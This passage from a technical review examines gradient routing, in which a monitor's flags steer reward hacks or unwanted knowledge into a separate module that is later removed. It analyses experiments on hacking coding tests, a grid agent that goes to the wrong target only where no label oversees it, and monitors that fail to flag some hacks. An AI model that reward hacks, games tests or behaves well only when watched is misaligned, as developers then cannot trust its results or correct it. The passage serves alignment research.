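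A weaker form of the effect could still explain why Ward and colleagues saw poorer separation with LoRA, as they suspect. But LoRA and MLP branches differ in other ways, including the non-linear operation inside each branch, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Each MLP branch has its own hidden values, which affect what it learns because the gradient of its W_down is the shared error signal multiplied by those values. If a hidden unit in the module is already active on prompts that allow a hack, the next hack produces a large update to its outgoing weights, and only a small update to those of a unit in the always-active branch that is nearly inactive on the same prompts. A branch that is ahead in learning the hack can therefore extend its lead, but keeping the branches separate does not determine which one gets ahead. In the control runs without masking, the misbehaviour survived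 the removal of one branch, as one would expect if neither had a systematic advantage. To control which branch learns the misbehaviour, developers need some further difference between them, such as masking or an adapter initialised towards hacking.

### Counting the pathways through a weight

The always-active weights may also have an advantage because more kinds of input use them. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed this in gated deep linear networks, where gates switch connections on or off for each input. The connections that are on behave like an ordinary linear network, which keeps the mathematics manageable, while the gates let the whole network compute non-linear functions.

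The main example has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. Each task is to carry information from one input group to one output group, so there are M² possible routes. A network could have a separate path for each route, or use the same hidden weights for all of them. Both designs can solve all the training tasks.

Let P be the number of routes that pass through a given set of hidden weights, B₁ the strength of the weights leading into and out of the hidden part, and B₂ the strength of the hidden weights themselves. When the network trains on all routes, Saxe and colleagues find that

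τB₁′ = (√P / M²) × B₂B₁ × [S − B₂B₁²D]

τB₂′ = (P / M²) × B₁² × [S − B₂B₁²D]

The expression in square brackets is the remaining error. S measures how strongly the inputs predict the outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary, and τ sets the time scale. The factors in front of the error are the fractions of the examples that each set of weights learns from. Each route accounts for 1/M² of the examples, so hidden weights that serve P routes learn from P/M² of them. These P routes connect √P input groups with √P output groups, so each set of outer weights serves only √P routes.

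With M = 10 there are 100 routes, and the factors are as follows.

| Design | Routes P | Factor for input and output weights | Factor for hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated path for each route | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Groups of two inputs and two outputs | 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Fully shared path | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |

At equal weights and equal error, the hidden weights of the fully shared path learn 100 times faster than those of a dedicated one. Saxe and colleagues describe the result as a race. When a network could use either kind of path, the shared one reduces the error first, leaving little error for the dedicated ones to learn from.

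The equations describe each design separately, so evidence about the race between them must come from networks that could use both. Saxe and colleagues trained such networks on only some of the routes and tested them on the others. A path dedicated to an untrained route would have learned nothing, so success on that route indicates shared weights. With M = 10, the networks began to learn the shared solution reliably when training covered about 40% of the routes.

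They found a similar threshold with real images. They rotated or scrambled handwritten digits and small photographs in up to 100 ways, and paired each version with up to 100 relabellings of the answers. Once training covered roughly 40% of all the combinations, error on the untrained ones was about as low as on the trained ones. In digit networks that used the leaky ReLU, a mild non-linearity, about 25% was enough. These percentages are specific to the tasks and network designs tested, so they do not predict how many environments a language model would need.

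The advantage also depended on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights still learned the routes they trained on but failed on the other routes. Much of their random initial structure survived training, so different inputs kept separate representations. As in the two-component example, learning faster leads to dominance only if the weights start small enough for the difference to build up.

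It is less certain how far this extends to ordinary networks, because Saxe and colleagues choose the gates in advance, whereas an ordinary network has to learn which units respond to which inputs. On one simple logical task, their equations closely matched a ReLU network that started from small weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) develops the same approach for ReLU networks. In its equations, how a pathway learns depends on its overlap with every other pathway that ends at the same output, so what one pathway has learned still affects what remains for the others to learn.

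### When the count matters for a reward hack

These networks learned harmless tasks, so applying the result to a reward hack is an inference. It seems most justified when the hack earns reward in many contexts and the designated module is active in few of them. Suppose a developer trains a model equally on 100 coding environments, and overwriting the test function earns full reward in all of them. If the module is active in only one, it learns from 1% of the hacks, while the always-active weights can learn from all of them. Those weights would probably learn the hack first, leaving little for the module to learn by the time it was active.

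A single module that is active in every environment would remove this disadvantage. Giving each environment its own module would not, because each module would still be trained on only 1% of the hacks, like a dedicated path in the race. The same reasoning suggests that a hack that works almost everywhere is more likely to end up in shared weights than one that exploits a fault in a single environment.

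Even a hack that earns reward in only one environment might depend partly on the shared, always-active weights. To replace a test function, a model has to know how to write one, and ordinary programming tasks also train that skill. The shared weights could therefore learn the skill while the module learns when to misuse it. Removing the module might then stop the hack but leave the model able to write test functions.

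Neither part has an advantage from pathway counting when both are active wherever the hack is rewarded. This is true of the main experiments by Ward and colleagues, where both branches are switched on whenever the model attempts the target task. In the arithmetic experiment with Qwen3-8B, the always-active branch also trains alone on separate programming problems, but those problems can't be hacked, so they give it no extra practice at hacking.

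Relative size can still matter when the two parts are active on the same inputs. Shilov and colleagues, for example, set aside only 64 of the 2,048 MLP hidden units in each layer. If every unit learned at the same rate and nothing steered the gradient, those 64 units would account for only about 3% of what the layer learned, by the same reasoning as in the example with one weight per component. Two branches of equal size avoid this disadvantage, but the module still has no advantage over the other branch until the developer changes which examples update which weights.

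## How does masking gradients steer a behaviour into a chosen module?

Gradient routing can give the designated module an advantage by stopping some examples from updating the always-active weights. It multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask whose values depend on the example. A value of 1 leaves an update unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a value in between weakens it. The mask does not affect the network's output, so both parts still help produce the answer and share the resulting error, but the developer decides which of them can learn from it.

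### The general rule

Training computes gradients backwards, from the loss towards the input. If a value v inside the network feeds into several later values u, the gradient at v is the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by the slope of u with respect to v. Cloud and colleagues add a factor α to every term:

routed gradient at v = sum over u of α × (routed gradient at u) × (slope of u with respect to v)

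The developer can choose a different α for each connection and each example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. In practice, a single line of code in a few layers is enough:

output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × detached activation

The detached activation passes no gradient back. It has the same value as the original, so the two terms add up to the activation whatever the mask.

Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge from a language model with a procedure called expand, route, ablate. They tried it on a small model trained on children's stories, some of which mentioned trees or forests. First they added new neurons to certain layers. During training, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected words from the tree stories, with larger reductions for words more typical of those stories. A mask multiplied the learning rate by 0 for "tree",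 0.585 for "bird" and 0.992 for "dad", so the original neurons learned nothing from "tree" and almost as much as usual from "dad". Finally they deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

The repair step can be essential. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the same researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. After a short repair, and even after some retraining on two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on ordinary text. The units held something specific to biology, but the rest of the network had also come to depend on them for ordinary text.

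### Diamond and Ghost

Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to reinforcement learning, in a game on a 5 × 5 grid with two targets, Diamond and Ghost. The developer wants the agent to go to Diamond. An episode ends when the agent reaches either target or after 32 moves. Each target has a label with a fixed probability, called the oversight level. If the agent reaches a target without a label, the training algorithm can detect that it reached a target but not which one. The agent can see which targets have labels, so it could learn to behave well only where its behaviour can be checked.

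The network contains a Diamond expert, a Ghost expert and a gate that mixes their outputs. The network earns a reward of 1 for reaching either target. When the target has a label, only the matching expert learns from the episode, and an extra term in the loss trains the gate to select that expert. Episodes without a label update both experts. After training, the researchers fix the gate so that only the Diamond expert is active.

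With labels on 5% of targets, the routed agent did about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as many labels. One of those methods, naive training, gave a reward of −1 for reaching a labelled Ghost and +1 for reaching any other target. The naively trained agent learned to avoid a labelled Ghost but go to an unlabelled one if it was closer than Diamond. The routed agent still walked onto Ghost when Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

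The mask alone was not enough to keep the two experts specialised. When an equal mix of the two replaced the gate, they specialised early in training but on average lost this specialisation later. A gate without routing did not reliably separate them either.

A later replication, based on the original code, casts doubt on the comparison with naive training. The naive agent improved at first and deteriorated only once it had learned to exploit the missing labels. The replication set aside some labelled episodes for testing and kept the version of the agent that performed best on them. With this early stopping, naive training did about as well as gradient routing at most oversight levels, and slightly worse at 1%. The game is therefore weak evidence that routing is needed to get good behaviour from few labels. It is still evidence that routing can put two behaviours in different parts of the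 network, which early stopping does not attempt. Early stopping also requires labelled episodes that are representative of the rest.

### Masking values or masking parameters

The effect of a mask depends on where the developer puts it. Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations, the values the network computes on the way to its output, while Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the parameters.

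A layer with two hidden units shows the difference. Suppose the input is 1, the always-active unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and both weights of the designated unit are 1. Ignoring non-linear operations, and with an error signal of 1 at the layer's output, a flagged example produces these gradients:

| Gradient | No mask | Mask on the always-active unit's value | Mask on its parameters |
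|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into the always-active unit | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight out of the always-active unit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Signal passed to earlier layers | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Masking the value still lets the outgoing weight learn from the flagged example, because that weight's gradient does not pass through the masked value. It also gives earlier layers a distorted signal, as if the always-active unit had not contributed to the output. Masking the parameters avoids both problems.

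Shilov and colleagues compared masking activation gradients with masking parameter gradients by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. With activation masking, the model's final losses were about the same as those a model trained without the biology articles had reached after 20% of its training. Masking parameters in every layer reduced performance much less. The deployed model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. The activation version also left some layers unmasked, which may account for part of the difference.

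Strict masking makes the combined model worse at biology, however, because a small module has to learn everything specific to the subject. With the module switched on, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. A version with a larger module, which also let biology articles update some shared weights, reached 70%. With the module removed, this version was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computing power, compared with 1% for the strict version. A developer who also wants to use the combined model therefore has to accept somewhat less complete removal.

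### A rule for three kinds of data

A monitor that flags some examples does not establish that all the others are clean. Shilov and colleagues therefore treat examples that are confidently clean differently from those that simply have no label:

| Example | Designated module when the model runs | Designated module learns | Always-active weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | on | yes | no |
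| Unlabelled | on | yes | yes |
| Known to be clean | off | no | yes |

The rule for clean examples prevents the problem that the virology model had, because the always-active weights are regularly trained to work alone. The rule doesn't require many clean examples. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the language to remove, 25% of the English stories were labelled as clean and the rest were treated as unlabelled.

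An unlabelled example of the misbehaviour can still train the always-active weights to produce it. How much of the misbehaviour those weights learn depends on leakage and absorption, which the mask does not directly control.

### Routing in reinforcement learning

Ward and colleagues adapt these rules to reinforcement learning in an algorithm called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). Each training step works as follows:

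1. The combined model, with both branches on, writes answers to the target task.
2. The deployed model, with the designated module off, writes answers to an anchor task. Ideally this is a similar task that offers no opportunity to hack.
3. The monitor divides the target answers into flagged ones (F) and unflagged ones (U). The anchor answers form a third set (A).
4. The algorithm computes an advantage for each answer. It subtracts the mean reward of the unflagged answers in the group and divides by the standard deviation of the whole group.
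5. The always-active weights receive the gradient (1/N) × [U + 0 × F + A], where N is the total number of answers and each letter stands for the summed gradients of that set.
6. The designated module receives the gradient (1/N) × [U + 2 × F].
7. The optimiser updates both branches.

After training, the developer removes the designated module. The monitor determines only which parameters learn from an answer. It never changes the reward for a target answer, so the combined model gets no extra reward for evading it.

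Suppose the combined model writes a batch of four correct answers to the banana question from object_qa. Two are plain, one contains "indeed" and one contains "actually". Only the answer with "actually" is flagged. The mean reward of the three unflagged answers is 1.033, and the standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.05.

The deployed model writes two more answers as anchors. Ward and colleagues had no separate anchor task in their small tasks, so they used the same task and subtracted 2 from the reward of any flagged anchor answer. The last two columns show how strongly each answer affects the two branches before division by N, which is 6. A positive number means the answer becomes more likely.

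| Answer | Module | Reward | Advantage | Push on always-active weights | Push on designated module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (two answers, each) | on | 1.0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| "indeed" | on | 1.1 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| "actually" | on | 1.1 | +1.33 | 0 | +2.67 |
| Plain, anchor | off | 1.0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| "actually", anchor | off | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

No gradient pushes the always-active weights towards saying "actually", and training on the anchor answers pushes them away from it. They are still pushed towards "indeed", because the monitor missed it. The mask alone therefore does not explain why a deployed model would avoid unflagged hacks.

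### Why flagged updates count double

Without a mask, the answer with "actually" would push each branch by 1.33, or 2.67 in total. Blocking one branch would halve that total, while the answer with "indeed" would still get the full 2.67. The combined model would then learn the unflagged hack faster than the flagged one, as if the monitor had imposed a small penalty. This would restore the incentive to evade the monitor, which routing is supposed to avoid.

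Doubling the gradient on the designated module restores the total to 2.67. The compensation is only approximate, because equal gradients may not change two branches' outputs equally. Ward and colleagues note that doubling works only if the branches have the same number of parameters. A much smaller module would probably need a different factor.

### Why flagged answers are left out of the baseline

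The ordinary GRPO baseline in this batch would be the mean of all four rewards, 1.05. The two plain answers would then have advantages of −1 each, and the answer with "indeed" would have +1. These add up to −1, so on balance the always-active weights would learn to make the answers they train on less likely. This would happen often, since flagged hacks tend to earn high rewards and raise the mean. Ward and colleagues found that it made the deployed model less stable. With their baseline, the advantages of the unflagged answers add up to zero.

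Normally the choice of baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, because its effects cancel out over all the answers a model could give. Here the always-active weights never learn from the flagged answers, so the effects may not cancel and the baseline can affect what those weights learn.

The change also has drawbacks. In the example, it raises the advantage of "indeed" from 1 to 1.33, which strengthens the lesson the developer would most like to avoid. And if only one answer in a group is unflagged, the baseline equals that answer's reward, so its advantage is zero and the model would learn nothing from, say, one honest answer among fifteen flagged hacks.

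### Why Adam needs a correction

Adam's rescaling of gradients can cancel the doubling as well as the mask. Suppose one weight in each branch receives its gradient only from hacks, the gradient would be 1 without routing, and the monitor flags 75% of the hacks in every batch. Routing changes the gradients to:

always-active weight: 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

designated weight: 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 = 1.75

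Ordinary Adam would still give both weights steps of the same size.

With the correction that Ward and colleagues use, Adam divides both updates by the size they would have without routing, about 1, so the designated weight learns seven times as fast. By the calculation for one weight per component, the always-active weight then learns one eighth of the behaviour instead of half. If the monitor's recall is q, the always-active weight's share is (1 − q)/2.

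Real weights also receive gradients from the intended task. When these are much larger than the gradients from hacks, they dominate Adam's estimate and weaken the cancellation. The correction matters most for weights that learn mainly from hacks, which are also the ones a developer most wants to control.

### Training the model that will be deployed

Steps 1, 5 and 6 improve the combined model, but the developer deploys a different one. Cloud and colleagues had already described this difficulty. They distinguish a capability, such as finding a path to a target, from a disposition, which determines whether the network uses that capability. Deleting the part that controls a disposition leaves the remaining parts to handle situations they never handled alone during training. Further training to repair the model could change its disposition again.

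Anchor updates train the always-active weights on these situations throughout the run. How much this matters depends on the task. In the arithmetic puzzles, Ward and colleagues used LeetCode problems as anchors, 64 for every 1,024 target answers. Leaving them out made little difference. The deployed model solved 77.8% of the puzzles instead of 79.2%, and hacked on 0.4% of attempts instead of 1.6%. The researchers suspect that anchors would matter more in longer training. In two of the six small tasks, leaving out anchor updates reduced the deployed model's performance on the intended task to almost zero. In a third, performance fell below the untrained model's.

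The always-active weights learn from every anchor answer, so they can learn a hack directly if the anchor task rewards it. The deployed model would then produce the hack more often in later anchor answers. A penalty for flagged answers reduces this risk but gives the deployed model some incentive to use hacks that the monitor misses. In the small tasks, this incentive applied to only 128 of the 640 answers in each step.

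Unflagged hacks do less harm when training on fixed transcripts, because hacks cannot become more common in the data. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, Ward and colleagues used a random 1% of the unflagged transcripts as anchors, although about 44% of the unflagged transcripts contained hacks.

### Several modules around a shared core

Routing can also steer different subjects into separate modules in one training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train language models from scratch with a large core that is always active and a small module for each sensitive subject. Their largest set of experiments covers virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. The developer can then switch on the virology module for a medical laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

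The rule uses two probabilities instead of a strict mask. On a virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns, and the core learns with probability p_as. On a general text, the core always learns, and with probability p_cr a randomly chosen module is active and learns too.

Roland and colleagues varied both probabilities in small models trained on children's stories. A score of 0.7 means that an ordinary model would need 70% of its training to reach the same loss. When the core never learned from the special topics (p_as = 0), the model scored 0.69 on topics whose modules were turned off. When the core always learned from them, the score rose to 0.89, because much more of the knowledge remained after the modules were removed. The score on general stories also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97. Blocking the gradient kept the topics out of the core, but it also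 removed some generally useful training. Even a model that never saw the removed topics scored 0.78 on them, because most of the language they use also appears in other stories.

The other probability, p_cr, controls how often a module is active on general texts. At intermediate values, the core scored about 0.93 without any module. At p_cr = 1, a module was active on every general text, and that score fell to 0.79. The core therefore has to train alone on some general texts, which serves the same purpose as anchor updates.

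At 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues also found that LoRA adapters and MLP branches differed little in how well they separated behaviours when both used the same routing rule. Ward and colleagues saw poorer separation with LoRA, but the two results are compatible because every text in Roland and colleagues' comparison had a label. The argument about identical gradients applies to examples that update both branches, which are much more common when many hacks go unflagged.

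### What happens at larger scale

Roland and colleagues compared routing with filtering the unwanted subjects out of the training data, using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Routing removed the subjects about as well as filtering at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on those subjects. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge.

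The trend therefore reflects the data more than routing, which only matched filtering. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and all the experiments concern knowledge in fixed texts. Roland and colleagues leave open whether the separation would survive later reinforcement learning.

The 5-billion-parameter model departed from the trend by being unusually good at virology with the virology module on. The researchers trace this to a change in how they combined gradients. Large models process a batch in small pieces and add up the gradients before each update. If the pieces have different masks, adding up the gradients before masking them lets a module receive gradients from texts it should not learn from. To prevent this, the researchers froze the appropriate modules separately for each piece.

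In a test on a 200-million-parameter model, the new method raised the score from 0.75 to 1.11 on subjects whose modules were on, and barely changed it on subjects whose modules were removed. However, a model without modules also improved on the same subjects, from 0.76 to 1.00, when each update combined different kinds of text. Much of the gain may therefore come from mixing the data better rather than from keeping the gradients separate.

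## Do examples that nobody flagged also train the designated module?

When the monitor misses a hack, the mask doesn't stop the always-active weights from learning it. Routing can still work if the module has already learned from flagged hacks most of what it would learn from the missed ones. Cloud and colleagues proposed that this happens and called the effect absorption.

### The hypothesis and what would refute it

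They set it out as a chain of three claims, each of which depends on the one before.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Flagged examples teach the module features that are useful for a broader task. | Deleting the module affects only the kind of example that the monitor flagged. |
| These features help the model on related examples without a flag, and so reduce its error. | Switching the module off during training leaves the error on unflagged examples unchanged. |
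| The rest of the network therefore does not learn the features. | The deployed model shows the behaviour as strongly as if the unflagged examples had trained an ordinary model. |

The last claim can be false even when the other two are true. If the module removes only part of the error, the always-active weights can still learn from the rest.

There are two ways the designated module could reduce what the rest of the network learns from an unflagged hack. The module may shrink the error on that example, leaving little for either part to learn, which Ward and colleagues call inoculation. Or it may take a larger share of whatever learning remains, and they use the word absorption only for this second effect.

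In the earlier example with two components, suppose the module has learned half of the behaviour from flagged hacks, the always-active weights have learned none of it, and the learning rates are equal. An unflagged hack then produces half the original error, however the components are built. With one weight in each component, the two still learn equally from the hack, so there is inoculation but no absorption. With two weights in each, starting at 0.1 and 0, the hack changes the module's output about 100 times as much as the always-active component's. If the larger weight starts at 1, the ratio is only 1.4. Absorption in the narrow sense therefore requires a component that becomes more responsive as it learns, and it depends on the starting weights.

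### Signs that a module learns more than its labels

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and restricted what it learned from the word "California" to one of the many values that pass from layer to layer. They then ranked the vocabulary by how closely each word's output vector lined up with that value. "California" came first, but the top ten also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, although they had not restricted what the model learned from any of those words.

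This supports the claim that a module's features are broader than its labels, but less strongly than it appears to, because language models tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts even without routing. The ranking also doesn't show whether the other values carry the same information.

The virology model is more informative because the researchers deleted units from it. The deletion caused a lasting increase of 0.18 in the model's loss on hazardous biology, and the increase was still 0.17 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. The deleted units had therefore held more than the ability to predict those words.

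Cloud and colleagues varied the share of tree stories that had a label and treated the unlabelled ones as ordinary stories. Whenever some labels were missing, deleting the routed neurons raised the loss on tree stories by more than data filtering did. But the loss on the other stories was also higher, and it grew with the amount of text they routed.

They ran the same test on DEMix, an older method that gives each kind of text its own expert. Only one expert per layer takes part in each prediction, so the expert for tree stories was inactive on every unlabelled story. When any labels were missing, deleting that expert made the model better at tree stories. The remaining expert had learned them from the unlabelled examples, without the tree expert's output, which might have reduced its error. This is consistent with a module absorbing what unlabelled examples teach only when it takes part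 in predicting them. However, the tree expert was also trained on far less text than the other one, so its inactivity may not be the only cause.

### Measuring leakage in a bilingual model

The strongest evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, who trained a 64-million-parameter model from scratch on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The stories contained 466 million English tokens (words or pieces of words) and 718 million Spanish ones. The researchers left a random share of the Spanish stories unflagged, so those stories updated both parts of the network.

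To find out how much Spanish reached the always-active weights, they needed a scale. They trained ordinary models on all the English data plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded how well each one predicted Spanish. For any deployed model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need in order to do equally well. Their measure of leakage is

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / unflagged Spanish tokens in the routed run

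A value of 1 means that the deployed model learned as much from the unflagged text as an ordinary model would have. Data filtering scores 1 by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

With 20% of the Spanish stories unflagged, the routed model saw 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens. After the designated module was removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two token counts, the leakage, is 0.0067. A filter would have to miss no more than about 0.13% of the Spanish text to match this. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for unflagged shares of up to 40%. At 40%, the model saw 287 million unflagged tokens, so even a leakage of 0.02 is equivalent to training an ordinary model on fewer than 6 million Spanish tokens.

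The result is more striking because the module was so small. If every unit had learned equally, about 97% of what the model learned from the unflagged stories would have stayed in the deployed model. Shilov and colleagues also let Spanish stories update the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output, and kept those embeddings after removing the module.

Some of the measured effect may be an artefact of deleting a component, which can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to certain words and so raise the loss even if much of the knowledge survives. For their other bilingual results, the researchers corrected this by fitting one adjustment per token after training. To simplify comparisons between model sizes, they omitted the correction when they measured leakage, so the leakage figures may be too low. With the correction, routing still withstands missing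 flags much better than filtering, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an artefact. Relearning tests, which measure how quickly a model recovers what it lost, are another check.

With 1% of the Spanish unflagged, routing removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as perfect filtering did, but the routed model's English was only about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training with a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish. In further tests, Shilov and colleagues varied how many English stories the monitor wrongly flagged and how many Spanish ones it missed. Routing's advantage over filtering in removing Spanish was largest when the monitor found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. When it found all of them, the two methods removed Spanish equally well.

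### Why larger models leaked less

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, at every proportion of unflagged data. The module had 64 hidden units per layer in every model, so its share of each layer's hidden units fell from 12.5% to about 3%. If the division of learning between the module and the rest of the network depended only on the number of units in each, leakage should have risen.

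However, the researchers lengthened training in proportion to model size, so the largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest. Either the larger size or the longer training could have reduced leakage. Part of the fall could even come from how leakage is measured. If the always-active weights learn a roughly fixed amount of Spanish before the module takes over, a longer run spreads that amount over more unflagged tokens, and the ratio falls. The trend is encouraging, but the models are far too small to predict leakage in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

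### What the gradients show

Low leakage shows where the knowledge ended up, but not how it got there. To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients that individual test stories produced in each part of the network, with no mask. Because the two parts differ so much in size, they divided the length of each part's gradient by the length of its parameter vector. This relative gradient norm measures how large an update is compared with the weights it changes.

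Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the designated module than English stories did, and larger ones there than in the always-active weights. This fits the idea that unflagged Spanish mainly trains the module. But in the always-active weights, the gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. If gradient size were all that mattered, these weights should have learned a good deal of Spanish from the unflagged stories.

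A larger relative gradient in the module also doesn't by itself mean that the module does most of the learning. Under plain gradient descent, a small step reduces the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient. Suppose the weights in both parts have the same typical size, and the module's relative gradient is twice as large. With 64 hidden units in the module and 1,984 in the always-active part, the module would account for only about 11% of the reduction in loss. To account for half, it would need a relative gradient about 5.6 times as large as that of the always-active weights. Adam changes these proportions.

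Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The always-active weights may change on Spanish stories, but mostly by learning to use what the module supplies. Those changes would be of little use once the module is removed, which would explain how leakage can be low even when the gradients are large. The measurements can't confirm this because they cover only the gradients' size.

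They also come from a model trained with every Spanish story flagged, so they show what an unflagged story would do only once the module has specialised under perfect labels. The same pattern might not develop when 40% of the flags are missing from the start, although the leakage results suggest that something similar does.

### A choice between several modules

An experiment by Roland and colleagues makes it less likely that a module learns from unflagged examples simply because it offers extra capacity. Their model had a separate module for each sensitive subject, and they removed the labels from half of its data. On unlabelled text, they kept all the modules active and let them all learn.

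The module that matched the subject learned far more than the others, although the training algorithm had no indication of which one that was. Spare capacity does not seem to explain the difference, because the unrelated modules should then have learned about as much. After the researchers deleted the relevant modules, the model was much worse at the removed subjects than models trained with data filtering or LoRA adapters, which both treated the unlabelled text as general data.

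As in the bilingual experiment, the labels were missing at random, so each unlabelled virology text resembled many labelled ones. Roland and colleagues say it is an open question what happens when labelling errors depend on a text's content. Such errors are more realistic for reward hacks, because a monitor tends to miss the same kind of hack repeatedly.

### Unflagged hacks in coding transcripts

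Knowledge of Spanish is also different from a tendency to cheat. Ward and colleagues ran the largest test on a misbehaviour, using Qwen3-32B and training transcripts of which half contained hacks. They labelled a random 20% of the hacking transcripts (10% of all the training data) and left the rest unlabelled among the honest ones.

The researchers tested the deployed model, which was trained with routing, on 99 new tasks whose grading could be exploited, using a prompt that told it to look for a way around the intended solution. It never hacked, and the researchers found no attempts to hack when they read its transcripts. A model trained only on honest transcripts, as if a perfect monitor had filtered the data, hacked on roughly 30% of the tasks, and the control run without routing hacked on about 80%. The routed model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest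 transcripts.

The random choice of tasks can't explain differences this large. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But each method had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rates vary between runs.

Without the provocative prompt, models trained with nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The model trained without routing was among them, and it solved more tasks honestly than the routed model did. The evidence for routing therefore comes from how the models responded to an instruction to hack.

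Absorption alone does not explain why the deployed model's hacking rate was zero. If the module had fully absorbed every unflagged hack, the always-active weights would have learned only from the honest transcripts. The deployed model should then have hacked on about 30% of tasks, as the model trained on perfectly filtered data did.

One plausible cause is that the always-active weights learned to counteract the module. During training, the module pushed the combined model towards hacking even on honest transcripts, and correcting this would have trained the always-active weights to push the other way. Removing the module would leave only that opposing push. This is an inference that nobody has tested in this model. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to hack when told to is not following its user's instructions, so a developer does not necessarily want a hacking rate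 of zero.

Another comparison in the same experiment tests absorption more directly. The researchers trained a module on the labelled hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the always-active weights on the unlabelled transcripts. A frozen module can reduce the error on unflagged hacks, but it can't learn from them. Routing gave better results, which suggests that letting the module keep learning helps. But the two procedures also differ in the order of training, and each was again run only once.

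### When flagged and unflagged hacks differ

The six small tasks with SmolLM2-135M test a harder situation, in which the monitor always misses certain forms of the hack. In most of them, the deployed model avoided those forms too. Ward and colleagues then made the monitor also miss a random share of the hacks it could normally detect. Even when it flagged only 10% of those detectable hacks, routing often reduced hacking considerably.

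Swapping the forms that the monitor could and could not detect had a larger effect in one task, which involves adding three-digit numbers. In this task, the model earns a bonus for the same intensifiers as in object_qa, and the monitor normally flags answers that contain "indeed". After the swap, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other tasks.

Low initial recall doesn't fully explain the failure. Before training, about 81% of the model's hacks in the addition task were of the form that became invisible, but in object_qa the monitor missed 80% of the initial hacks and routing still worked. The model writes its own training examples in these tasks, so the form it comes to favour during training may matter more than the initial mix. Self-written examples also make the tasks an uncertain test of absorption, since a deployed model may avoid an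 unflagged hack just because the combined model rarely produced it.

Ward and colleagues looked for absorption in such tasks and call their evidence for it weak. In exploratory experiments that they describe only briefly, gradient norms did not differ strongly between the two branches, whereas in the bilingual model they did.

Different starting weights may partly explain the disagreement. Shilov and colleagues trained the whole network from random values, so the features needed for Spanish had to develop during routing and could do so inside the module. Ward and colleagues started from a pretrained model that already used the word "actually" sometimes. Each branch needed to add only a small change, and both could build it from the same existing features. In the two-component example, an early lead has little time to grow when the required change is small.

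This explanation is also an inference, because the experiments differ in module size, type of training and unwanted behaviour as well as in starting weights. If the explanation is right, absorption would be weaker for misbehaviours that a pretrained model can already almost produce, which probably include many reward hacks.

### Can the starting weights do the work alone?

If a module absorbs a behaviour because it already has relevant features, a developer could try to supply those features at the start and do without flags. A small experiment from July 2026 tested this with Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems that had the run_tests() loophole. It used pairs of solutions to the same problem, one that hacks and one that doesn't, and computed the average difference between the model's internal values on the two, which gives a direction in the space of those values. One half of a LoRA adapter started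 aligned with this direction and the other half with its opposite. Training then updated both halves on every answer, without a mask.

At the end of training, the combined model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Resetting the half aligned with hacking to its starting values reduced the rate to 0.195, a fall of 63%. This fall is consistent with absorption without labels, but the deployed model hacked at almost as low a rate, 0.22, in a control run with the two starting directions reversed.

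The two deployed rates differ by 0.025, but the evaluations used only 32 problems. With one answer per problem, each rate would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.10. Even if each rate averaged four independent answers per problem, the standard error of the difference would be 0.05, twice the observed difference.

The fall from 0.529 to 0.195 is about three standard errors with one answer per problem, which is too large to be sampling error, so resetting half of the adapter did reduce hacking. But the reversed start led to nearly the same result, so the fall doesn't show that the starting direction concentrated the hack in that half. The deployed model also solved only 17% of the problems, and 15% in the control run, so part of the fall may come from losing half of what the adapter had learned.

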